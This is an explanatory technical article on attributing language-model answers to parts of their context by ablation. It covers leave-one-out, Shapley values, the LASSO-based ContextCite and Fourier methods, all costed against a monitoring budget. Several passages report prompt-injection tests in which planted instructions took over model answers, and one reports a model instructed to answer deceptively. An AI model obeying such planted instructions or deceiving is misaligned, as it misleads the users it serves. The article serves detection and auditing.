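# Budgeting Causal Probes to Monitor Deployed Language Models

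## What is a causal probe, and why can it not be run on every output?

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text before it. Companies that offer these models to the public usually give them much more than the user's question, such as retrieved web pages, uploaded files and earlier parts of the conversation. This material is called the context, and it can cause mistakes in the answer. For example, when someone asked about cheese that would not stick to pizza, Google's AI Overviews, which answers search queries with generated text, advised adding glue to the sauce. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) trace this advice to a joke Reddit comment in the context.

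A causal probe tests an explanation like that one. The investigator changes one part of what produced the output, here by deleting the joke, then runs the model again and checks whether the output still occurs. One such test takes little compute. But nobody knows beforehand which part to change, so explaining a single answer can take hundreds or thousands of runs, and a large service gives millions of answers a day.

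### One probe, step by step

The investigator first divides the context into *units*, the candidate causes that a probe can remove or alter. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences as units, but a unit could also be a word, a paragraph or a whole document. The number of units is $n$.

Removing or replacing one or more of them is an *ablation*. Cohen-Wang and colleagues simply delete the text. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, put a placeholder where it stood. In their example a model rates the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, and with a placeholder in the third position the rating turns negative. A *mask* is the record of what a given run keeps: a list of $n$ ones and zeros, with 1 for a unit that stays and 0 for one that goes. (Some authors swap the two digits.)

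Next comes the choice of what to measure. Running the model afresh on the shortened context would give a new answer in new words, and someone would then have to judge whether it amounted to the old one. The usual way round this is to keep the original answer and compute how probable it is now. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and since the investigator already has those tokens, one run over context, question and answer yields all of them. In symbols, for a mask $v$,

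$$f(v)=\log p(R \mid C_v, Q),$$

where $R$ is the original answer, $Q$ the question and $C_v$ the part of the context that the mask keeps. This $f$ is the *value function*. Other choices are possible (Kang and colleagues use a version of the log-probability that does not grow with the length of the answer), but the idea is the same. One run of the model that computes $f$ for one mask is a *scoring pass*, and it is the natural unit of cost for everything that follows.

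Suppose the glue answer has a log-probability of −12 given the full context (these numbers are invented). The investigator deletes the joke, rescores the same answer and gets −19, a drop of 7, which makes the answer about 1,100 times less probable. Deleting a passage about oven temperatures lowers the log-probability only to −12.1, so the investigator can set that passage aside. When just one sentence of a long answer is at issue, as is often the case, Cohen-Wang and colleagues score that sentence alone, given the part of the answer before it.

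If deleting a passage causes a large drop in the probability of the answer, the passage led to the answer, even if it doesn't support it. For example, if the model misread a correct article, deleting the article lowers the probability of the mistake, whereas a search for text that supports the answer would find nothing. Knowing which passage led to the answer is therefore more useful for investigating errors.

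### Reading a state is different from changing it

Anyone who goes from here to the research literature will meet the word "probe" in another sense. There it mostly means a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output, and predicts from them some property such as whether a statement is true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, use it so, and so does Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), where the classifiers serve as cheap safety monitors. "Activation classifier" is a safer name, because such a classifier changes nothing in the model. (When Barez and colleagues write "causal probing" they mean something narrower than a causal probe in general: using a classifier to find a direction in the activations, and then intervening on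 that direction.)

The difference matters because a state can carry information that the rest of the computation never uses. A barometer predicts storms, but moving its needle does not change the weather. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count simple shapes, then copied activations from its run on a picture with two objects into its run on a picture with one. In the last layers, classifiers could read the count from the object positions with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the classifiers were much less accurate, but the transplant changed the answer from one to two.

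That test used a small model and synthetic pictures. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google, after instructing it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, once by their weight in an existing truth classifier and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the classifier flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups was smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. The features the classifier weights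 heavily therefore do have some effect on the model's answers, but their weights are a poor guide to which features affect the answers most.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a ladder of three kinds of claim that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung holds associations, the middle one the effects of interventions, and the top one counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung is not enough to establish claims on the next, and an accurate classifier shows only an association. Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims about model internals are mostly unverifiable. The effect of deleting a passage from a stored prompt seems easier to check than most, since the investigator can run the model on the edited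 prompt and see the result. But that result holds only for that prompt and that edit, and does not show that the same passage would mislead the model when it is asked another question.

### Three kinds of unit

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses one framework to look for causes in parts of the context, the model's internal components, and the examples in its training data. Ablation follows the same logic in all three cases, but the computation it requires differs.

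Masking one part of the context takes one scoring pass, and so does testing one internal component, such as an attention head (a small part of the network that moves information from one position in the text to another). The investigator overwrites the component's activation during the run, often with the value it takes on a reference prompt, and lets the run continue. But there can be far more components to test than parts of the context. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each takes a separate pass to test. Coarser units, such as whole layers, require fewer passes but give a less precise answer.

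Training examples cannot be deleted at run time, because their influence is spread through the model's weights. The direct test is to remove the example from the training set and train the model again. A scoring pass over 200 passages of 100 tokens each reads about 20,000 tokens. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which three fairly small models were each trained on 550 billion tokens of differently filtered data. Retraining at that scale takes over 27 million times as many tokens as the scoring pass, for a single mask. *TRAK* (2023), which offers a substitute that needs less compute, reports that accurate estimates by retraining may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of models trained from scratch. This is impractical for investigating the previous day's bad answers, so daily monitoring by direct intervention has to work with the context and the internals.

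### From single probes to scores

An *attribution* gives each unit a score for its contribution to the output. The simplest method is *leave-one-out*, which removes each unit in turn, records the drop, and puts the unit back before removing the next.

$$\tau_i = f(\text{all units}) - f(\text{all units except } i)$$

This takes $n+1$ scoring passes, one for the full context and one for each removal. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out in *AttriBoT* that with a long context, these passes can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the answer. There is no general way to avoid this for exact scores, but there may be for approximate ones. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of evaluations depends on the tolerated error and stops growing with $n$ if the higher-order terms in the value function's expansion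 shrink fast enough when units are faded out gradually. They also prove that no method of the same general type can improve on their count by more than a constant factor. However, each of their evaluations involves differentiating through the model, so it takes more compute than a plain scoring pass and requires access to the weights.

Leave-one-out only ever looks at contexts with a single gap. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players, takes in every possible context:

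$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all units and $f(S)$ is the value function when only the units in $S$ remain. If the units are added to an empty context one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the units in $S$ are added before unit $i$, and the bracket is the gain when $i$ is then added. The Shapley value is therefore the average gain from adding $i$, over all orders.

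An example from Wang and colleagues shows how leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ. The question is who is taller, Alice or Charlie. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, another that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the answer "Alice" needs both. For simplicity, let $f$ be 1 when the model has both passages and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 1, because removing either one lowers $f$ from 1 to 0. The Shapley value gives each passage ½, because a passage raises $f$ only when it is added second, which happens in half of the possible orders. Shapley values always add up to the difference in $f$ between the full context and the empty one, which is 1 here. Leave-one-out scores don't have to, and in this example they add up to 2.

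Neither result is a mistake. Leave-one-out measures whether the answer would have survived the loss of one particular passage, so an auditor who wants to know that should use it. However, it shows almost no effect when two passages each suffice for the answer. The Shapley value handles such cases better by averaging over many contexts that the model never received.

It also takes far more computation. The exact value requires $f$ for all $2^n$ masks, or about $1.6\times10^{60}$ for 200 passages. In practice, one draws random orders, adds the units one by one and scores after each addition. Every order shares the empty and the full context, so $m$ orders take $m(n-1)+2$ passes, which is 19,902 for a hundred orders over 200 passages. Wang and colleagues find that such estimates are poor with few orders and need a great deal of computation with many, particularly when contexts are long.

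### Telling a good attribution from a bad one

Some methods save compute by using fewer masks. They typically measure $f$ on some masks and fit a simple function, called a *surrogate*, to predict it on the rest. The simplest surrogate gives every unit a score and adds up the scores of the units that remain. Work on these methods commonly uses three measures of quality.

The first is the fit on held-out masks, meaning masks that played no part in the fitting:

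$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_v \bigl(\hat f(v)-f(v)\bigr)^2}{\sum_v \bigl(f(v)-\bar f\bigr)^2}$$

where $\hat f$ is the surrogate and $\bar f$ the average of $f$. Perfect prediction gives 1. A surrogate that does no better than always guessing the average gets 0, and a bad one can fall below that. Kang and colleagues compute it on 10,000 random masks per output, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, on 1,000. For a context of 200 passages, even the smaller check costs about five times as much as leave-one-out, so this is a measure for developing methods and hardly one to compute on every audited output. There is a subtler worry too. A mask drawn uniformly at random keeps about half the units. A high $R^2$ on such masks shows that the surrogate works for contexts with some 100 of their 200 passages missing, while the answer under investigation came from a context with none missing.

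The *linear datamodeling score* measures only how well a method ranks the effects of different masks, so a method that gets every effect wrong by the same factor can still score a perfect 1. To compute it, one draws random masks, predicts each mask's effect by summing the scores of the units it keeps, and takes the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects. The score was first used in work on training data, where the measured values come from retrained models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines it for that setting with random subsets of a fixed size and an average over the randomness of training. When the score is applied to context, scoring passes replace retraining.

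Then there is the *top-k log-probability drop*. Remove the $k$ units with the highest scores, all together, and see how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

$$D_k = f(\text{all units}) - f(\text{all units except the top } k)$$

When two methods are applied to the same answer with the same $k$, the one with the larger drop has identified the more important units. No method can produce a larger drop than leave-one-out at $k=1$, because leave-one-out tests the removal of every unit, but another method can at larger $k$, because units may act jointly. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still lists this measure and the linear datamodeling score as the existing metrics for context attribution. The drop's practical advantage over the other two measures is that it takes only one more pass once the scores and the full-context value have been computed.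 An operator can therefore run it on every audited answer to check directly that the suspected passages mattered.

### A service with a budget

This invented example uses round numbers to make methods easier to compare. A service gives 10 million answers a day, each with 200 retrieved passages behind it. One answer in 100,000 is bad, or 100 a day. For each bad answer, three passages are responsible and the other 197 hardly matter. The operator sets aside 100,000 scoring passes a day for causal probes, or one for every 100 answers.

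Leave-one-out takes 201 passes per answer, so the budget covers 497 answers a day. Covering all 10 million would take about two billion passes, about 20,000 times the budget. If the operator picks the 497 at random, they will include a bad answer about once every 200 days, and about 20,000 bad answers will go out in that time. Estimating Shapley values from a hundred random orders would use up the day's budget after five answers.

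So the operator must decide which answers to *audit*, that is, to select for closer examination, including any causal probes that requires, and how many interventions to run on each audited answer. Activation classifiers may help with the first decision because they take little enough compute to run on every answer. Both decisions draw on the same budget of 100,000 passes. At 20 passes per answer instead of 201, that budget would cover 5,000 answers, provided that 20 passes are enough to find three passages among 200.

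## What does assuming only a few causes save, and what does it guarantee?

Leave-one-out uses one scoring pass per unit, and each pass gives information only about the unit removed. Removing many units at once makes each pass more informative, even when all the units matter. But using fewer passes than units requires assuming that only a few units matter.

### Removing half the units at a time

Suppose that effects add up. The value under a mask $v$ is then a baseline $b$, plus a weight $w_i$ for every unit that stays, plus an error $e$:

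$$f(v)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i+e$$

Suppose the measurement errors are independent from run to run, with variance $\sigma^2$, as when, for example, the investigator samples a new answer under each mask and a judge grades it. Leave-one-out estimates $w_i$ as the difference between two measurements, one on the full context and one on the context without unit $i$. The variance of this estimate is $2\sigma^2$, or $\sigma^2$ if the investigator has measured the full context enough times to make its error negligible.

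Compare four passes over three units with the masks 111, 100, 010 and 001. Unit 1 stays in the first two and goes in the last two, so the investigator takes the difference of the averages:

$$\hat w_1=\tfrac12\bigl[f(111)+f(100)\bigr]-\tfrac12\bigl[f(010)+f(001)\bigr]$$

Units 2 and 3 each appear once on each side of the minus sign, so their effects cancel, leaving $w_1$ plus an error of variance $\sigma^2$. Grouping the same four measurements differently gives $w_2$ and $w_3$ with the same precision. Leave-one-out also needs four passes here, but its estimates have twice the variance.

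The advantage grows with the number of units. If each unit is kept in half of the $m$ masks, and each pair of units shows all four combinations of kept and removed equally often, each weight can be estimated with variance $4\sigma^2/m$. For 200 units, the smallest such design has 204 masks. Its variance is $\sigma^2/51$, about a hundredth of leave-one-out's, with almost the same number of passes. Statisticians call this a weighing design because it can be used to weigh several light objects accurately on an inaccurate scale, by weighing them in groups. Masks drawn by tossing a coin for each unit come close to this balance if there are enough of them.

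All of this improves precision but does not reduce the number of passes needed. The 200 weights and the baseline make 201 unknowns, and with fewer than 201 measurements, infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly.

### What sparsity adds

In the running example, three of the 200 passages cause a bad answer. There are 1,313,400 ways to choose three passages from 200. If each pass returned only a yes or a no, 21 passes could in principle distinguish them all, since $2^{21}$ is about 2.1 million. A scoring pass returns a number, which can carry more information. The problem is therefore easier than 201 unknowns would suggest, because most of them are zero and the main difficulty is finding out which.

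One could fit every possible set of three and keep the best. For ten causes among 200 passages there would be about $2\times10^{16}$ sets, so in practice people use the *LASSO*, a form of regression that solves an easier problem:

$$\min_{b,w}\ \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(f(v_j)-b-\sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error over the $m$ masks. The second is a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the total absolute weight, so a unit gets a nonzero weight only if this reduces the squared error by more than it increases the penalty. In a perfectly balanced design, the LASSO moves each ordinary estimate towards zero by $4\lambda$ and sets any estimate smaller than that to exactly zero. This removes small chance effects and keeps larger real ones, but makes the real ones somewhat too small.

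A central result of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is that on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ randomly designed measurements are enough to find $k$ causes among $n$ candidates (summarised in Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011, *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*). This number grows almost in proportion to $k$ but only logarithmically with $n$. Without noise, $2k$ well-chosen linear measurements determine a vector with $k$ nonzero entries, which would be six measurements for the running example.

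Six masks of zeros and ones are too few to tell 200 passages apart. Each mask either keeps or removes a passage, so six masks allow only 64 patterns. Many passages would share a pattern, and no calculation could separate them afterwards. The general theory allows any real number in a measurement, but a passage can only be in the context or out of it.

### The conditions

The theory requires the set $S$ of units that matter to be small, $|S|\le k$. Deleting any sentence changes a language model's probabilities a little, so the weights outside $S$ won't be exactly zero, but approximate sparsity suffices if the leftover $\sum_{i\notin S}|w_i|$ is small enough to treat as error. This may well hold for a single factual claim, but probably not for a summary that draws on every paragraph of a report.

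The masks must also keep units apart. Wainwright (2006), in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, states this condition for the matrix of measurements, here the matrix $V$ with one row per mask and one column per unit, each column shifted to average zero:

$$\bigl\|V_{S^c}^{\top}V_S\,(V_S^{\top}V_S)^{-1}\bigr\|_\infty\le 1-\epsilon$$

If we predict the column of any unit that does not matter from the columns of the units that do, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1. If the investigator always removes a harmless heading together with the poisoned paragraph below it, the two columns are identical, the coefficient is 1 and the condition fails. The columns in $S$ must also not be near-copies of one another, which formally means that the smallest eigenvalue of $V_S^\top V_S/m$ must stay above some positive constant. Masks drawn by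 independent coin tosses satisfy both requirements once there are enough of them.

Then there is the size of the effects. The penalty has to be high enough to suppress the largest of $n-k$ chance correlations and low enough to leave the weakest real cause standing, so that, roughly,

$$\min_{i\in S}|w_i|\ \gg\ \lambda\ \gg\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n-k)}{m}}$$

Because of the square root, halving the weakest effect that one can detect takes four times as many masks.

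The last condition is that the response is linear, $f(v)=b+w\cdot v+e$, with an error $e$ that does not depend on the mask. Removing two units together must then change the value by the sum of their separate effects, which does not hold if the units interact.

### Predicting, estimating and naming

"The LASSO works" can mean that the surrogate predicts the value under new masks, that the estimated weights are close to the true ones, or that the nonzero weights belong to exactly the units in $S$. These guarantees require different conditions, so an auditor should know which one they are relying on.

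Accurate prediction requires weaker conditions than finding the right causes or their weights. Suppose the masks always keep or remove a heading and a paragraph together, and only the paragraph affects the output. The surrogate can wrongly give all the weight to the heading and still predict perfectly, provided that new masks also keep or remove the two together.

For estimated weights, Arias-Castro and colleagues quote a bound on the mean squared error proportional to $(k/m)\log(n)\,\sigma^2$ when every measurement vector has length one. Masks that keep half the units are much longer vectors. If we rescale the bound for these masks, which is an inference and not part of the theorem, the total squared error over all 200 weights is about $k\ln n$ times $4\sigma^2/m$, up to an unknown constant. The balanced design without sparsity gives $n$ times $4\sigma^2/m$, so in the running example sparsity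 reduces the factor from 200 to about 16, up to the same constant.

Naming exactly the right units is the hardest goal, because overlooking a passage with a tiny effect makes the list wrong even though it hardly changes the predictions or the total error. Someone looking for a poisoned passage rarely needs the exact list. The harmful passages only need to be at the top of the ranking, and a few harmless ones with small weights further down add only some reading time.

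### Thirty-six passes for the running example

Wainwright works out the constant for the hardest of these guarantees. Let every entry of the measurement matrix be an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and let the errors be normal too. As the problem grows, the probability that the LASSO finds exactly the right units, with the right signs, goes to one if $m$ exceeds

$$2k\ln(n-k)+k+1$$

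by any fixed percentage of the first term, and goes to zero if $m$ falls short by any fixed percentage. For $n=200$ and $k=3$ the formula gives 35.7, or 36 passes. The table applies it to other cases and to the operator's budget of 100,000 passes a day.

| Causes $k$ | Passes, 200 passages | Answers covered per day, 200 passages | Passes, 2,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 7,692 | 18 |
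| 3 | 36 | 2,777 | 50 |
| 10 | 116 | 862 | 163 |
| 18 | 207 | 483 | 293 |
| Leave-one-out | 201 | 497 | 2,001 |

With three causes, the operator can audit more than five times as many answers as with leave-one-out, and a context ten times longer needs only 14 more passes. With 18 causes among 200 passages, there is no saving over leave-one-out. Covering 5,000 answers a day would allow only 20 passes per answer, well below the threshold for three causes.

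These numbers show the scale of the problem but are not a specification. The theorem applies in the limit as the number of causes, among other quantities, goes to infinity, and here there are only three. In Wainwright's simulations, with 128, 256 and 512 candidates, the success rate climbs steeply around the predicted threshold, and more steeply in the larger problems, but all of them have at least a dozen causes. The formula also leaves out the noise level, because the theorem concerns a limit in which every real effect is large compared with the remaining error. With 36 passes, it is easy to miss a weak cause.

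Masks also aren't normally distributed, though recoding 0 and 1 as −1 and +1 gives them the same mean and variance as standard normal entries. *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) proves that the same threshold holds when most entries of the measurement matrix are zero, so the result applies to at least one design other than the plain normal one. For coin-toss masks on a context, Cohen-Wang and colleagues rely on theorems from a later textbook by Wainwright, which give a count of order $k\log n$ but not the constant needed to calculate a figure like 36.

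A more serious difference is that the theorem assumes the error is random and independent of the masks. When a surrogate is imperfectly linear, its error is determined by the mask, so repeating a mask gives the same error.

### ContextCite

Applying all this to the context of a language model takes little more than the LASSO and a way to delete sentences. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, draws each mask by tossing a fair coin for every sentence, computes the probability $p$ of the original answer under each mask, and transforms it to

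$$g=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

It then fits a LASSO with a fixed penalty of 0.01 to the pairs of masks and transformed probabilities, and reports the weights as attribution scores.

The transformation, called the logit, is used because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a linear function can take any value. For an improbable answer, the logit nearly equals the log-probability, and at a log-probability of −12 the two agree to five digits. They differ much more when the answer is nearly certain, because the log-probability cannot rise above zero but the logit keeps growing. A sentence that raises the answer's probability from 99% to 99.9% therefore still gets noticeable credit.

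In ContextCite's main illustration, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. With 32 ablations, ContextCite finds two sentences that account for most of the effect on the answer. The measured values fall into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing those two sentences, and the effect of removing both is nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Wainwright's formula gives 22 passes for two causes among 98 units, so 32 is plausible for a case this clean.

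Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked how typical such cases are, using 1,000 examples each from a news summarisation dataset and a question-answering dataset. They removed each sentence of the context separately and called it relevant if its removal changed the probability of the statement by a factor of two or more. Usually only a handful of sentences were relevant, even though contexts in the second dataset average 103 sentences. This is the paper's best evidence for sparsity, but the test can undercount relevant sentences. Like any leave-one-out test, it misses duplicated facts, and sentences that each change the probability by less than a factor of two may matter in combination.

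Assuming sparsity improves the fit. On held-out masks from the same two datasets, the LASSO predicts accurately after a few ablations, while ordinary least squares has a larger error. This is expected because, with fewer masks than sentences, infinitely many sets of weights fit the measured masks perfectly, and least squares does not favor the sparse one. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on three datasets and two models, by both the top-$k$ log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. Using more ablations, up to 256, improved it further. The linear datamodeling score was lower when the units were single words. A statement can depend on many words at once, and words depend on each other more than sentences do, so whether the assumption holds depends partly on the choice of unit.

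The investigator can use the token probabilities from the same passes to fit a separate surrogate for each sentence of the answer, with almost no extra computation. The number of passes therefore doesn't grow with the number of doubtful claims.

The test closest to safety monitoring uses poisoned contexts, in which someone has planted an instruction meant to take over the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report three sets:

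- In 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the planted sentence had the highest score in 90% of cases and was among the top three in all of them.
- In 22 attacks on the same model with an optimised string of characters, which were the successes out of 1,000 attempts, it ranked first in 85%.
- In 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B with a different optimised text, it ranked first in 90 cases.

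The paper's summary figure of more than 95% fits only the last set. The other sets are so small that two or three cases change the result noticeably. In one apparent miss, the model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and instead of the planted string, ContextCite identified a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused the article without the planted string, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

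### How later methods compare

Researchers have kept the basic method. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) fits a LASSO to sentence masks, but picks the penalty by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts masks left out of the fit. It also gives more weight to masks that leave the prompt nearly intact, as did LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers' predictions. ContextCite weights all masks equally. Which weighting is better remains unsettled. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that equal weights identified more influential sentences than the weights of Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, particularly with few ablations. But when Pan, Murugesan and colleagues compared the methods at 40 model calls in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*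 (2025), SHAP outperformed ContextCite on three datasets. (Their own method, which chooses each mask based on earlier results, beat ContextCite at 20, 40 and 60 calls.) The two studies used different value functions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Two papers tried ContextCite on AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. In *The Why Behind the Action* (2026), five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have led to an agent's action. ContextCite and leave-one-out performed almost identically, and the shortest list of top sentences from each method included a marked sentence in 81% of cases. *Tokengeist* (2026) used 64 ablations on conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and notes that this leaves the fit underdetermined. This alone is not a problem, because assuming sparsity is meant to handle underdetermined fits. By Wainwright's formula, 64 passes are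 enough for at most six causes among 77 sentences.

ContextCite did worse in a harder poisoning test by Wang and colleagues. They inserted the same malicious instruction five times at random places in documents of more than 10,000 words, split the documents into 100-word passages, and had each method select five passages. With 500 ablations, 72% to 90% of the passages ContextCite selected were malicious, depending on the dataset. Their own search method reached 94% to 98% in about the same computing time, while leave-one-out reached only 17% to 21%. One copy of the instruction is enough to produce the malicious answer, which makes the test difficult. If five passages each suffice, a coin-toss mask removes all of them only once in 32 tries on average, and the answer barely changes in the other 31. Leave-one-out does even worse because it never removes more than one copy.

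In the best settings reported in *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026), the number of masks $N$ grows faster than the number of units $M$, although the paper describes it as scaling logarithmically with $M$. The paper sets $N=c\log K$, and in those settings $c$ is $M$ or $M/2$ and $K$ is $2\sqrt M$ or $4\sqrt M$. For 11 sentences, with natural logarithms, one of these settings gives about 21 masks, against 12 passes for leave-one-out. For 200 passages, the same setting would give about 670 masks, more than three times as many passes as leave-one-out.

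Picov and Goru fit weighted least squares without a sparsity penalty, so the $k\log(n/k)$ guarantee doesn't apply to their method. On a question-answering dataset, the method agrees better with human labels than leave-one-out does, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.46 against 0.27 for contexts of 9 to 11 sentences. However, it apparently uses more runs, and they don't compare it with ContextCite. The method saves calls to an expensive closed model by having a smaller open model score the closed model's answer under every mask. The scores therefore describe what the smaller model depends on, and the closed model may depend on different sentences.

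### Most of the noise is misfit

Scoring the same answer under the same mask twice gives the same number, apart from tiny numerical differences, so Liaw and colleagues treat the measurement as a deterministic function. Repeating a mask therefore wastes a pass, and the $\sigma^2$ in the formulas above must represent the gap between the model's actual response and the best linear surrogate, rather than noise between repeated measurements.

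The example of Alice and Charlie, where $f$ is 1 if both passages are present and 0 otherwise, shows what that gap does. Over coin-toss masks, the best linear surrogate is

$$\hat f=-\tfrac14+\tfrac12 v_1+\tfrac12 v_2$$

The fit identifies the right two passages but gets their effect sizes wrong. It predicts 0.75 for the full context, where the true value is 1, and a drop of ½ when one of the two passages is removed, where the true drop is 1. Its $R^2$ is two thirds, and more masks will not raise it, because the measurements contain no random error to average out.

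Real models behave similarly. Butler and colleagues gave the LASSO between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ masks, which for 200 units would be about 3,000 to 12,000. Its fit levelled off, while a surrogate that included interactions kept improving on the same measurements. The LASSO's remaining error therefore came from structure that a linear function cannot express.

This also changes the comparison with leave-one-out at the start of the section. Without random error, leave-one-out measures the effect of each single deletion from the full context exactly, and the hundredfold gain in precision from balanced masks disappears. Coin-toss masks estimate a different quantity, the average effect of a sentence over contexts with about half of the other sentences missing. Estimating the effects of single deletions without testing them all requires another assumption, such as Liaw and colleagues' assumption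 about gradual fading. They tested their method only on 12 chunks of text with a one-billion-parameter model, and they concede that at this size it may be faster to measure every deletion directly.

Removing half the sentences from a context can also change its meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, then that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The surrogate will accurately describe how the model responds to such altered texts, but no user sent them. A separate problem arises when a statement follows from an earlier part of the answer. If the model has already written that a man was born in 1990, then "he is 34 years old" needs no support from the context, and the sentence with his date of birth may get no credit.

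An operator can check for some of this with a modest number of extra passes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest keeping a few masks out of the fit and testing how well the surrogate predicts their results. Measuring the top-$k$ log-probability drop for the named passages takes two more passes, one of them on the full context. An audit in the running example then takes 48 passes (36 for the fit, 10 held out and these two), so the daily budget covers 2,083 answers.

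## How can combinations of causes be found without testing every combination?

The LASSO gives each passage one weight, which cannot show that two passages matter only together. In the example of Alice and Charlie, the model answers "Alice" only if it has both passages, and the best linear surrogate gives each a weight of ½. If instead each passage states outright that Alice is taller than Charlie, either is enough, but the weights are again ½ each, as are the Shapley values. Yet an operator who wants to stop the answer needs to delete only one passage in the first case and both in the second.

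Real questions often depend on several passages. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested models on questions that require separate pieces of evidence, and found that performance falls to the level of the piece in the least favorable position in the context. One badly placed passage can therefore lower performance even when the others are well placed, much as a missing passage does in the example.

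### The cost of testing them all

To test whether two passages interact, an investigator can score the context with both passages, with each one removed in turn, and with both removed, then check whether the separate effects add up to the effect of removing both. Testing all pairs among 200 passages this way takes 20,101 passes: one on the full context, 200 with one passage removed and 19,900 with two removed. The operator's daily budget of 100,000 passes would cover four answers. Testing every set of three as well would bring the total to 1,333,501 passes, more than 13 days' budget for one answer.

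The number of combinations of up to $d$ of $n$ units grows as $n^d$. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier methods that score every combination scale to only about 20 units. Their method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), and its successor, ProxySPEX, handle hundreds of units by assuming that few combinations matter and searching for those directly.

### A formula with a term for every combination

Both methods use a Fourier expansion. The familiar Fourier transform writes a sound as a sum of pure tones. For masks, the place of the tones is taken by parities, which record only whether a number is odd or even:

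$$f(v)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in T}v_i},\qquad F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{v}(-1)^{\sum_{i\in T}v_i}f(v)$$

Every set of units $T$, including the empty set, has one coefficient $F(T)$. The value of a mask is the sum of all these coefficients, with $F(T)$ added if the mask keeps an even number of the units in $T$ and subtracted if it keeps an odd number. The formula is exact for any value function, because it has $2^n$ coefficients for $2^n$ masks.

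When there are two passages and the model needs both, $f$ is 1 for the mask 11 and 0 for the other three masks, so each of the four coefficients is either ¼ or −¼. The coefficient for passage 1 is negative because the mask 11 keeps one unit of the set {1}, an odd number.

| Coefficient | Both passages needed | Either passage enough |
|---|---|---|
| $F(\emptyset)$ | ¼ | ¾ |
| $F(\{1\})$ | −¼ | −¼ |
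| $F(\{2\})$ | −¼ | −¼ |
| $F(\{1,2\})$ | ¼ | −¼ |

As a check, suppose the model needs both units and the mask is 10. The mask keeps one unit of {1}, none of {2} and one of {1,2}, so the value is ¼ + ¼ − ¼ − ¼ = 0, as it should be.

The coefficients for the single passages are the same in both columns, so no linear surrogate can tell the two situations apart. The weight of unit $i$ in the best linear surrogate is $-2F(\{i\})$, which is ½ here. The coefficient of the pair is positive when both passages are needed and negative when one can replace the other. The squared coefficients, leaving out $F(\emptyset)$, sum to the variance of $f$ over coin-toss masks. All three are the same size here, and a linear surrogate captures the two for single passages, so its $R^2$ is two thirds.

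The full set of coefficients is the *spectrum*. A spectrum is *sparse* if nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, and *low-degree* if the large ones belong to small sets of units. There are as many coefficients as masks, so any practical method requires a sparse spectrum.

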